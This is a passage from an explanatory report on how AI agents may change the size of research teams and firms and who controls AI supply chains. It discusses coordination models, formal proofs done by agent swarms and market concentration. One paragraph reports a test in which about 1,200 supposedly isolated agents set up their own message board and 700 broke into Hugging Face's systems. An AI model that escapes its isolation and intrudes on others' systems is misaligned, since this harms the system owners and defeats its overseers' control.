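These results don't contradict the return of the single author. Fourie compares fields and researchers with each other, so he would miss a change that happened everywhere at once. More single-author papers would also lower the average only slightly. If six out of 100 five-author papers had one author instead, the average would fall from 5 to 4.76. The margin of error in the test of research leaders was larger than the estimated effect, so Fourie could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

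Fourie's explanation is that it was too early to see an effect. In a survey from early 2026, 20 percent of 1,260 quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents, and most of the increase had come since late December 2025. Papers by teams formed after that would mostly appear in the second half of 2026 or later.

### A peak in 2027 or 2028?

Fourie forecasts when teams will stop growing in fields where AI could eventually do all of the hands-on work. In his central estimate, this happens once AI does about 91 percent of that work. To estimate when AI will reach that level, he uses measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a person would need.

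If AI can handle tasks of length a, and half of all research tasks take a person less than h, Fourie assumes that AI can do a share of

a / (a + h)

of the tasks. With h at eight hours, a model that can handle eight-hour tasks can do half of them. It has to handle tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, to reach 91 percent.

Extending METR's trend gives a peak in early 2027 (90 percent range mid-2026 to early 2028) if researchers use each new ability immediately, and in mid-2028 (mid-2027 to mid-2029) if they take time to adopt it. But research teams may never use AI for every task it can do. If their use levels off somewhere between 80 and 100 percent of those tasks, Fourie estimates about a 50 percent chance of a peak.

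Seven of the 30 fields depend so little on physical work that the model predicts their teams will eventually shrink. One of them is political science, where researchers may still need to win the trust of officials they interview. Fourie scored only physical work, so he may have underestimated how many tasks in such fields need a person.

He limits the dated test to algebra and number theory and to theoretical computer science. Both scored zero, and the model predicts a later peak for any field with a higher score. The forecast fails if AI is confirmed to be doing enough of the work in these fields but author counts show no peak in records through the end of 2029. An earlier decline in a more physical field would count against the predicted order, and a second peak within the same field would count against the model's basic shape.

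If the forecast fails, the error could be in the model or in the test's assumptions about AI progress and authorship. Author counts are a particularly weak part of the test because they can fall while laboratories stay the same size. For example, if nine researchers in a laboratory write three papers a year in groups of three, and with AI each writes one alone, the number of authors per paper falls from three to one, but the laboratory still has nine researchers. The number of people laboratories employ would be a better test.

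### One researcher and dozens of agents

In some mathematics projects, very few people already direct many AI agents. Two of the largest involved formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a programming language (here, Lean) so that a computer can check every step.

In August 2026, one researcher at Anthropic set dozens of agents to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that closely follows Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. The agents finished in about 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics.

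The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician already had a five-year grant to do the same job. He said the result showed what formalization could now do but taught nothing about mathematics.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math described a second project in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof runs to as many as 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. Dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff formalized it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

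Both projects produced far more than almost anything a few people could have formalized by hand, and did so with much smaller teams. They may also have had small budgets. The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, this would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read.

The headcount depends on where the project begins, though. Four other people built Prove2Me, the platform that divided the Fermat proof into parts and tracked them, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group that includes two of the builders. Counting all four raises the total from one to five. A broader count would also include the Anthropic staff who trained the model and the generations of mathematicians who worked out the proof.

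The classification project probably replaced nobody. One person on the Lean community forum (2024) called it "hopeless" to get people to formalize the proof because it was so long. According to another post, many experts had left the field once the classification was announced. When a small team does work that nobody would otherwise have done, more gets done and nobody is replaced. The Fermat project comes closer to replacing someone, since a person already had funding to do it.

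### When a computer can't check the answer

Formalization suits small teams unusually well. The agents have a published proof to aim for, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but doesn't have to read 13 million lines of code. Software firms lack such a complete check, so their reviewers face a backlog of AI-written code.

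Most research resembles software more than formalization in this respect. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own. Even so, the projects no longer needed a team for the engineering, though they still needed people who knew the subject to judge the answers.

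In Fourie's terms, the agents could replace a team's members but not its leader. This division may be hard to sustain, because members usually learn judgment by working on a leader's projects. Hao and colleagues found that junior scientists who used AI became leaders sooner, but that papers using AI had fewer junior authors. If laboratories hire too few team members, they could eventually run short of people who can direct the agents.

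## What limits the size of a firm, and could AI remove the limit?

Someone who directs dozens of AI agents still needs music, legal advice and marketing. Hiring employees to supply them makes the firm large, but it can stay small by buying them from other companies. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms have employees when they could buy every piece of work on the market. He answered that, on top of the price, a buyer bears the expense of finding a supplier, negotiating, writing a contract and checking the result. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. An employer avoids many of them because a manager can tell an employee what to do.

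But managers also cost money, and their work gets harder as a firm grows. According to the business school IMD's summary of Coase's theory, a firm expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out through the market.

### Make or buy

Suppose an animation studio needs music for a film. A staff composer costs €50,000 in wages and €10,000 in managers' time. An outside composer charges €44,000, but finding one, negotiating and checking the work costs the studio €20,000. The table shows the total cost of each option as AI makes management and transactions cheaper.

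| Effect of AI | Composer on staff | Outside composer | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €60,000 | €64,000 | Staff |
| Management and transaction costs both halve | €55,000 | €54,000 | Outside |
| Management costs halve, transaction costs fall by a tenth | €55,000 | €62,000 | Staff |

When both costs halve, the studio switches to the outside composer because transaction costs fall by €10,000 and management costs by only €5,000. If AI mainly helps managers, the composer stays on staff. Coase's theory therefore doesn't predict whether AI will make firms smaller or larger. Earlier computers also lowered both costs, which may be one reason research on their effect on firm size is mixed.

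### Why AI could make firms smaller

The costs of using a market come largely from tasks that AI agents may soon do cheaply. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether suppliers keep to them. An agent could ask many suppliers for quotes at once, compare them and follow up on the work. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. If these costs fell and others stayed the same, firms would buy more and employ fewer people.

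Some of the saving could disappear because everyone has the same agents. If 100 studios each ask three composers for a quote, the composers receive 300 requests in total, but if each studio's agent asks 100 composers, they receive 10,000, and most of their quotes don't lead to work. Shahidi and colleagues mention this kind of congestion as a new problem that agents could create.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that AI also makes it cheaper to combine the work of many suppliers. If every supplier's software connects directly to every other's, ten suppliers have 45 connections to maintain and 100 suppliers have 4,950. If each supplier connects once to a shared standard instead, there are only ten and 100. Companies tried this before AI, but their systems broke whenever a supplier changed its data format. Language models can often still work out what the data means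 after such a change.

A firm could then do most of its work through specialized agents that belong to other companies, keeping only a thin layer that assigns tasks and checks results. This works best when each result doesn't depend on the others. Checking five results individually takes five checks, but checking that every pair is consistent takes another ten. Klein and Wieczorek therefore don't expect the arrangement to suit bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems.

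They expect large firms to break up mainly where knowledge changes quickly, as in law, medicine and software. A specialist who keeps up with new regulations can spread the cost over hundreds of clients, while a company that does this for itself pays all of it. In more stable fields, such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to make large firms larger. They also predict that a few giant companies will run the layer that connects everyone else, and that medium-sized firms will suffer most.

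Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds technology for this kind of business, and they leave the main tests of their theory to future research. A large company could also use the same standard to connect its own departments, so cheaper connections don't necessarily favor small firms.

### Why AI could make firms larger

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that human limitations keep firms from growing forever. People can explain only part of what they know, and they explain it slowly. Most would also rather not work, so employers have to supervise them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. But the paper also points out that nobody can yet be sure which goals an agent has learned in training. Firms may therefore still have to supervise their agents.

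Large firms also lose information between levels of management. Klein and Wieczorek describe a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson in which part of every instruction is lost at each level. Suppose each manager directs ten people, and 90 percent of an instruction survives each level. After four levels, the instruction reaches 10,000 people, but only 66 percent of it survives. If AI raises that share to 98 percent per level, the firm can add a fifth level with 100,000 people, and 90 percent of the instruction still reaches them.

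Another advantage of small firms is local knowledge. The manager of a shop may know that a nearby school has a festival on Saturday, while headquarters does not. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people on the spot can respond to such facts faster than any central planner. AI could weaken this argument by recording what only the manager used to know and helping headquarters process far more of it. A chain could then plan orders for all its shops, warehouses and trucks together. Local managers would have less freedom, and owning many shops would become more attractive. People on the spot would still have an advantage in using facts that nobody records, such as which customers can be trusted with credit.

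Hadfield and Koh add two reasons why firms that use agents could keep growing. Agents that do more work produce more data, which a firm can use to improve all copies of an agent at once. Agents may also be able to apply what they learned in one industry to another. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which it gradually becomes cheaper for a firm to maintain many different abilities, until the economy suddenly switches from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

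### Passing hard problems upward

Firms also organize people by what they know. In a theory that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers solve routine problems and pass the harder ones to experts, so the firm doesn't have to train everyone as an expert. An expert's span of control, the number of workers one expert can support, grows as workers solve more problems alone.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to this theory. In the model, AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so people who know the subject have to check its work. AI can do tasks itself or help people do them, and a firm can give it to workers or to experts. In all four combinations, the span of control first narrows and then widens as AI improves.

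A hypothetical law firm handles 1,000 questions a month. Ten junior lawyers take 100 each and pass the 200 hardest to one partner, who has time for no more. AI then does half of the juniors' work. The firm needs only five juniors, but the 200 hard questions still fill the partner's time, so the partner's span of control falls from ten juniors to five. Later, with better AI and more skilled juniors, only 50 questions need the partner. If the firm then has four juniors, they take up a quarter of the partner's time, so one partner could support 16.

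The span narrows for a different reason when AI helps the juniors or supports the partner. The firm can then hire less knowledgeable juniors, who at first pass more questions upward. Demand for experts may therefore stay the same or rise for a while, so Xu and colleagues warn firms against cutting senior staff too early.

A narrower span makes a firm smaller only if the number of experts stays the same. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) address size more directly. In their related model, basic AI makes firms smaller and advanced AI makes them larger. The model leaves out the extra work of checking AI's mistakes, which Xu and colleagues include. This omission could matter most for basic AI, which presumably makes the most mistakes.

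### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg distinguish two abilities to explain how AI could change the size of firms. Competence is how well a person or an AI agent does a task such as coding or writing, and coordination is how well they work with others.

In their main example, a firm with *m* members produces the following amount per member:

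L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the firm's competence and y is its members' average coordination. The middle part is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly while the firm is small and levels off at about 5.75. The last part is the effect of having more colleagues. When y is below 1, this part shrinks as the firm grows, because members spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over.

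A firm should grow until the benefit of dividing the work a little further no longer covers the extra coordination losses. This happens at

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. More competent members make a firm more productive at every size, but they don't change the best size. The table shows how much coordination matters, with output calculated for a competence of 1.

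| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.91 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| 1 | No limit | Levels off at 5.75 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising |

Imas and colleagues start with six coders whose coordination is 0.75. Each scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing. The firm needs both skills, so their weak writing limits their competence to 1.8. Each produces 5.0 when they work together, compared with 3.6 alone. If six more coders arrive, each would produce 4.8 in a single firm of 12, so they form two firms of six.

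Now six writers with the opposite scores replace the new coders. A team of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5, and each member produces 13.8. The best team size is still six. It rises to seven only when each team adds someone who has a coordination score of 0.97 but is weak at both tasks and would come last on a test of individual skill.

The best size changes very quickly as coordination approaches 1, but a firm loses little by being smaller than that. At a coordination of 0.99, a firm of 57 produces only about 1 percent less per member than one of 174. A modest advantage of being small, such as knowing the local customers, could outweigh this loss. The formula is therefore a better guide to a firm's maximum size than to its minimum.

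In this model, a firm's size includes copies of AI as well as people, so a firm of 174 could be 174 people or three people and 171 copies. Better coordination among AI agents could therefore make a firm much larger by this measure while its headcount falls.

### Four kinds of AI and two markets

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price. They compare two markets. In the deep market, buyers will take any quantity at the same price. In the niche market, the price falls as firms sell more, and buyers want no more than 200 units. The table shows the results for four kinds of AI in an economy of 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators.

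| AI | Abilities | Deep market | Niche market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) | About as good as the average person at tasks and coordination | Human firms next to AI firms of about seven copies | AI firms |
| Supercompetent | Better than everyone at tasks, average at coordination | Human coordinators work with AI | Teams of coders and writers |
| Supercooperative | Coordination above 1, but not better than everyone at tasks | One giant AI firm | Human firms and mixed firms |
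| Superintelligent | Better than everyone at both, with coordination above 1 | One giant AI firm | Coders and writers work alongside AI firms |

Making AI more competent doesn't create a giant firm. Even supercompetent AI works best in groups of about seven copies. Imas and colleagues prove that a single firm takes over only when the coordination parameter is above 1 and the market is extremely large. When the parameter is below 1, more firms of limited size form as the market grows.

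Imas and colleagues note that the sudden jump describes the limit of a very large market. In a market of ordinary size, the jump is less dramatic. With a coordination of 1.01, a large firm that becomes a thousand times larger produces about 7 percent more per copy. With 1.05, it produces about 41 percent more. A small extra cost, such as transport over longer distances, could cancel the 7 percent gain.

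People keep some work in the niche market because the giant's advantage depends on selling a lot. Most coders and writers also accept lower pay. Even with minimal AGI, everyone has a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where renting one AI copy costs 1. Coordinators' pay falls from 2.41 to 1.30. With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn only 0.48, but this is more than the specialists' 0.39 because coordinators make the highly competent AI copies more productive. Coordinators are the first to lose their jobs once AI coordinates better than they do.

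How fast people lose work depends on which of the AI's abilities improves. In another version of the example, people can earn as much elsewhere as an AI copy costs. When the AI's competence rises, a mixed firm replaces its specialists gradually. When the AI's coordination rises from 0.80, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper, and all 12 lose their jobs at once. The best all-AI firm at that point has only about 11 copies, so sudden job losses don't require a giant firm.

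Firms may shrink again after the jump if coordination keeps improving, because fewer AI copies can then produce everything buyers want. Imas and colleagues therefore describe a path on which firms get smaller, then become very large, then shrink again. They call these outcomes scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

A giant firm in this model has no power over prices. Imas and colleagues assume that an outsider could offer to replace the whole industry if that made everyone better off, so a firm that makes every sale still only breaks even. A real outsider would need customers, data and a lot of money before it could make such an offer. The model is therefore more useful for studying who produces than what a dominant firm would charge.

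### How well do AI agents work together?

According to the model, the most important question is whether AI's coordination is close to 1. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that ten times as many agents achieve only three to five times as much. A single agent that uses ten times as many tokens does better.

In the model's terms, Ord's estimate puts coordination between 0.48 and 0.68, which gives a best size of about two to four copies. This is a rough illustration, because Imas and colleagues chose the number 1.75 as an example and did not measure it. Ord's estimate also leaves out the main advantage of a group, which is speed. Clark reports that four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent to get the same result but could finish in half the time, so a firm that needs results quickly may be willing to pay for the extra tokens.

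Imas and colleagues also cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. The agents misunderstood one another, lost information when they handed work over or didn't check results properly. In other tests, extra agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. The tests used much weaker models than today's.

Newer models still have trouble sharing information. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which four agents had to make a decision together. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong answer, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in about 85 percent, and nobody knows why. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

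Agents can also spend too much of their capacity on communication. *s³* (2026) trains agents in groups of four and tests them in groups of up to 16. If every agent sends one message to all the others, four agents receive 12 messages in total and 16 agents receive 240. Each message takes up room the receiving agent could use for its own reasoning. AI agents exchange text much faster than people, but they still have limited attention.

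Better organization can help. *AutoSwarm* (2026) gives agents separate responsibilities and has them review shared work. It raised the success rate on long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. *AgentFugue* (2026) lets agents working on the same problem read short notes on what the others have tried, which improved both group and individual results. The coding company Cursor found that its agents avoided changing important parts of a program even when they needed to. Cursor now lets agents make such changes if they leave an explanation for the others.

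People may not have to design these arrangements for long. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, writes that he had expected coordinating agents to take careful planning, much like building a company. He now thinks he was wrong because newer models learn to organize the work themselves.

It is less clear how far the benefits continue as groups grow. In a physics search described in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), groups did better than isolated agents. The best score rose from 7.06 with five agents to 10.56 with 18, but 48 agents reached only 10.76. In a second search, five agents did slightly better than 48. *AIRA_2* (2026) predicts the performance of AI research agents using a formula with diminishing returns built in, so it adds little evidence that returns diminish.

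Larger groups can work well if the task is narrow and the agents have a suitable way to communicate. *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026) describes robots that had to move together as a flock. When 64 of them communicated in ordinary language, the flock broke into 15 groups and moved at half the intended speed. When the robots used signals learned in training, their error in direction fell as the flock grew, from 2.79 degrees with eight robots to 0.34 degrees with 1,024. Keeping a flock together is much simpler than running a company, but the result suggests that ordinary language is part of the problem with large groups.

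Large groups of agents have also coordinated when nobody wanted them to. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another set up their own message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that hundreds of agents can act together without a manager, but these agents weren't doing the work they had been given, as an employer would need them to.

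These results suggest that AI's coordination is improving but remains well below 1 on most kinds of work. They don't settle the question, because most compare groups with single agents on one test. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies, while keeping the computing power per copy fixed. Researchers could then see how close each new model comes to the threshold.

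### Limits that would remain

Even if AI's coordination rises above 1, a firm can't sell more than people want to buy, which is why smaller firms survive in the niche market. Demand is limited in many real markets too, since people need only so many tax returns and have only so many hours to watch films. A giant could still grow by entering other markets, as in the model Hadfield and Koh describe.

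Physical work also reduces the advantage of better coordination. A delivery company needs a van for every route, however well its agents plan together. If vans, drivers and fuel make up 80 percent of its costs, cutting all other costs in half lowers its total costs by only 10 percent. A smaller rival with a better-placed warehouse might match that saving.

Imas and colleagues assume that firms can rent as many copies of an AI as they like at the same price, but the world has a limited number of chips to run them on. If demand pushes up the price of chips, every firm that uses AI pays more. This helps firms that rely on people, but it doesn't necessarily help a small AI firm compete with a large one. A shortage would hold back the largest firm more than others only if its suppliers couldn't deliver enough. Imas and colleagues mention limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as reasons a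 single firm might not take over in practice.

Relying on many copies of one model is also risky. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan officers, each with a 1 percent chance of missing a new kind of fraud. If they make mistakes independently, about ten will miss it. If the bank instead uses 1,000 identical copies of an AI with the same 1 percent chance of error, there is a 99 percent chance that none will miss it and a 1 percent chance that all of them will. Hadfield and Koh warn that shared errors could make the whole economy more fragile. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A large firm could protect itself by using several different models, though these might not work together as well as identical copies. Splitting the bank into ten smaller ones would not help if all ten used the same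 AI.

People's ability to oversee AI agents may be the tightest limit on firm size for now. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That figure is a personal judgment, and one researcher directed dozens of agents in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where a computer could check every step. In work that can't be checked this way, a firm that wants people to supervise its agents closely will need more employees as it adds agents.

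Governments can also limit the size of firms. Competition authorities can block mergers or punish a dominant firm for shutting out rivals. But a firm does not usually break competition law by becoming large through cheaper production. Existing rules would therefore slow growth through takeovers more than growth through better coordination.

Finally, AI agents might not have to belong to the same firm to work well together. Imas and colleagues study coordination inside firms and leave out transaction costs between firms. If copies of the same model in ten companies can share information and divide work as easily as copies in one, the ten companies can get most of the benefits of size without merging. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which AI agents cooperated better when they could make formal contracts. But companies would still have reasons to hide information from their rivals, even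 if their agents could share it instantly. One large firm would therefore keep an advantage in work that depends on such information.

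## Who controls the AI models on which small producers depend?

Production can spread across thousands of small firms while a few companies control the AI models those firms all need. For example, ten companies whose agents work well together can stay separate but still rent the same model from one supplier.

Suppose 1,000 animation studios each make one film a year and sell it for €3.6 million. Each pays €3 million in wages and €300,000 for an AI tool, which leaves €300,000. Each studio has only 0.1 percent of sales, so the industry's concentration is very low. But if only one company supplies the tool and it doubles its fee, the increase uses up the €300,000 each studio had left. The studios may be able to pass part of the increase on to film buyers, since their rivals face it too.

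### From chips to customers

A studio's AI tool depends on a chain of companies. Some design and manufacture chips. Cloud companies install the chips in data centers and rent them out, and developers use them to train models. Application companies then build products on the models, and stores or streaming services bring the results to customers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also counts capital, data and research as layers of the chain. One company can work at several stages. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells products that use them.

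The table shows who leads at each stage. The chip figures come from Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and the data center figures come from the research group Epoch AI. The cloud shares come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), and the older figure for models comes from Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024).

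| Stage | What the share measures | Leading companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Market for AI chips, August 2026 | Nvidia | about 90% |
| Chips | AI computing power supplied, November 2026 | Nvidia | about 60% |
| Data centers | AI computing power owned, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% |
| Cloud services | Customers' spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%), Google (16%) | 61% |
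| Models | Spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft, both with OpenAI's models | 69% |
| Distribution | World ebook market | Amazon | over two-thirds |

The two figures for Nvidia probably differ because Google itself uses many of the chips it designs, which add to the world's computing power but barely count in sales. The lower figure therefore better reflects how much AI depends on Nvidia. The higher one is closer to Nvidia's share of the market that a company faces when buying chips.

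Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated since early 2024, when the five companies in the table had 63 percent. In cloud services, by contrast, the three leaders' combined share slipped from 62 to 61 percent in a year, while the whole market grew by 55 percent. Google gained three points and Amazon lost three. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time, but the analyst behind the figures expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or sell.

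The leaders are also spending on a scale that few others can match. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet and about $170 billion for Microsoft. Meta, which mainly builds data centers for its own use, plans up to $145 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the three big clouds are all short of capacity, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

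*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chain chokepoints, cautions against inferring market power directly from shares like these. These shares can also go out of date quickly, as the figure for models shows.

### Why a few developers could win

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Vipra called the competition fierce but still thought the market could tip toward a few suppliers.

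A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each kind of work, and relatively little each time somebody uses it. Computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. At that pace, computing for a leading model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026.

Suppose two developers each spend €1 billion a year on training, and each task costs €1 to run. The smaller one sells 100 million tasks at an average cost of €11, and the larger one sells a billion at an average cost of €2. At a price of €3 per task, the smaller developer loses €800 million and the larger one earns €1 billion, enough to double its training budget. If the better model then attracts more customers, the gap widens. A general model also spreads its training cost over coding, travel planning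 and health advice, while a developer that serves one industry has to recover the whole cost from that industry.

Competition between two developers with equally good models doesn't necessarily solve this. Each can win the other's customers by cutting its price, until the price barely covers the €1 of running costs and neither recovers its training budget. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in 2024. Small producers benefit while it lasts, but a developer can only sell this cheaply as long as investors or a profitable parent company pay for the training. When some developers drop out, the rest are freer to raise prices.

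Using AI to do AI research may add to the leading developers' advantage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. A developer can use its best model for research before anyone else can rent it, which could help the developer stay ahead with its next model. How long such a lead lasts depends on how soon the model goes on sale and how quickly rivals learn the same methods.

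### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A model developer can also compete with its customers by selling finished products. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarizes Korinek and Vipra's concern that developers will have growing incentives to combine with makers of consumer products and with suppliers of chips and data. Anthropic already sells access to its models to companies that make coding tools, and also sells its own tool, Claude Code.

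Suppose an independent coding company charges each customer €100 a month and pays €77 of that for AI. Cursor's gross margin of 23 percent would imply about the same share if AI were its only direct cost. The developer that supplies the model spends €50 to run it, so it could offer an equally good tool for €70 and earn €20 per customer. At that price, the independent company would lose €7 per customer, even if it were just as good at making software. It can survive by finding a cheaper model or by offering something the developer doesn't, such as a choice between several models.

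Nvidia faces a similar problem as a supplier, because its customers are becoming its rivals. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that large cloud companies that design their own chips accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center sales in one quarter. Google's chip program is the most mature, according to *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and Google and Amazon now sell chips to outside customers too. OpenAI is developing a chip with the chip company Broadcom.

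This kind of entry can help small producers. At the 75 percent profit margin that Huxiu reports, one of Nvidia's $30,000 chips costs about $7,500 to make. A cloud company with an equally good chip of its own could avoid paying much of the difference and charge its customers less. But the companies best placed to challenge Nvidia already lead in data centers, so competition in chips may increase while the same few companies operate at more stages of the supply chain.

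Investments link companies at different stages of AI production without a merger. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon both invested in Anthropic. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to back its rivals. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, which Korinek and Vipra describe as a possible takeover in disguise.

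### What limits the suppliers' power?

Prices have fallen quickly when developers competed. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent within 20 months of GPT-4's release. By November 2024, the top models were so similar that users comparing answers would have preferred the first-ranked model to the second-ranked one only about 55 percent of the time. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could catch up.

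Switching AI models is easy for a writer who pastes text into a chatbot, and fairly easy for a program that sends questions to a model over the internet. It is harder for a firm that has tested hundreds of instructions on one model, or trained an AI developer's agents on its own procedures, because the firm has to check all that work again. A firm can switch more easily if it keeps its records in a form any model can read.

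Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers of closed models can charge. The best open models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Suppose an open model does work worth €100 to a studio and costs €10 to run, while a closed model does the same job better, producing work worth €120. The studio will pay at most €30 for the closed model, because above that price the open one leaves it better off. If the open model can't do the job at all, it doesn't limit the closed model's price. Open models therefore limit prices more for routine work than for the hardest tasks, where a few months' lead can decide whether a model can do the job.

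A downloaded model also stays available if its developer raises prices or shuts down. Large models still need rented chips, though smaller ones can run on a laptop. The supply of new open models is less secure, because somebody has to pay for training them. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and doing so helped it catch up with earlier developers. A company with different goals could decide not to release its next model openly.

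Better training methods could help more developers enter the market. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent capability growth to algorithmic progress. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 69 million hours to complete 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, far below the $4 billion that the old trend implies.

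The best models may cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The estimate also covers only the computing for one successful training run, and developers need many experiments to find out what works. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

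Some of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. A newcomer who starts from an open model might achieve similar gains without paying for the first stage. But leading developers can apply better methods to far more chips, so cheaper training makes it easier to build a good model, though not necessarily the best one.

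### Nearly three weeks without the best models

A company can suddenly lose access to an AI model for reasons unrelated to price, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality, and the law firm advises companies to consider whether they need such checks.

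Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government cited security concerns and used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods to other countries. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on July 1.

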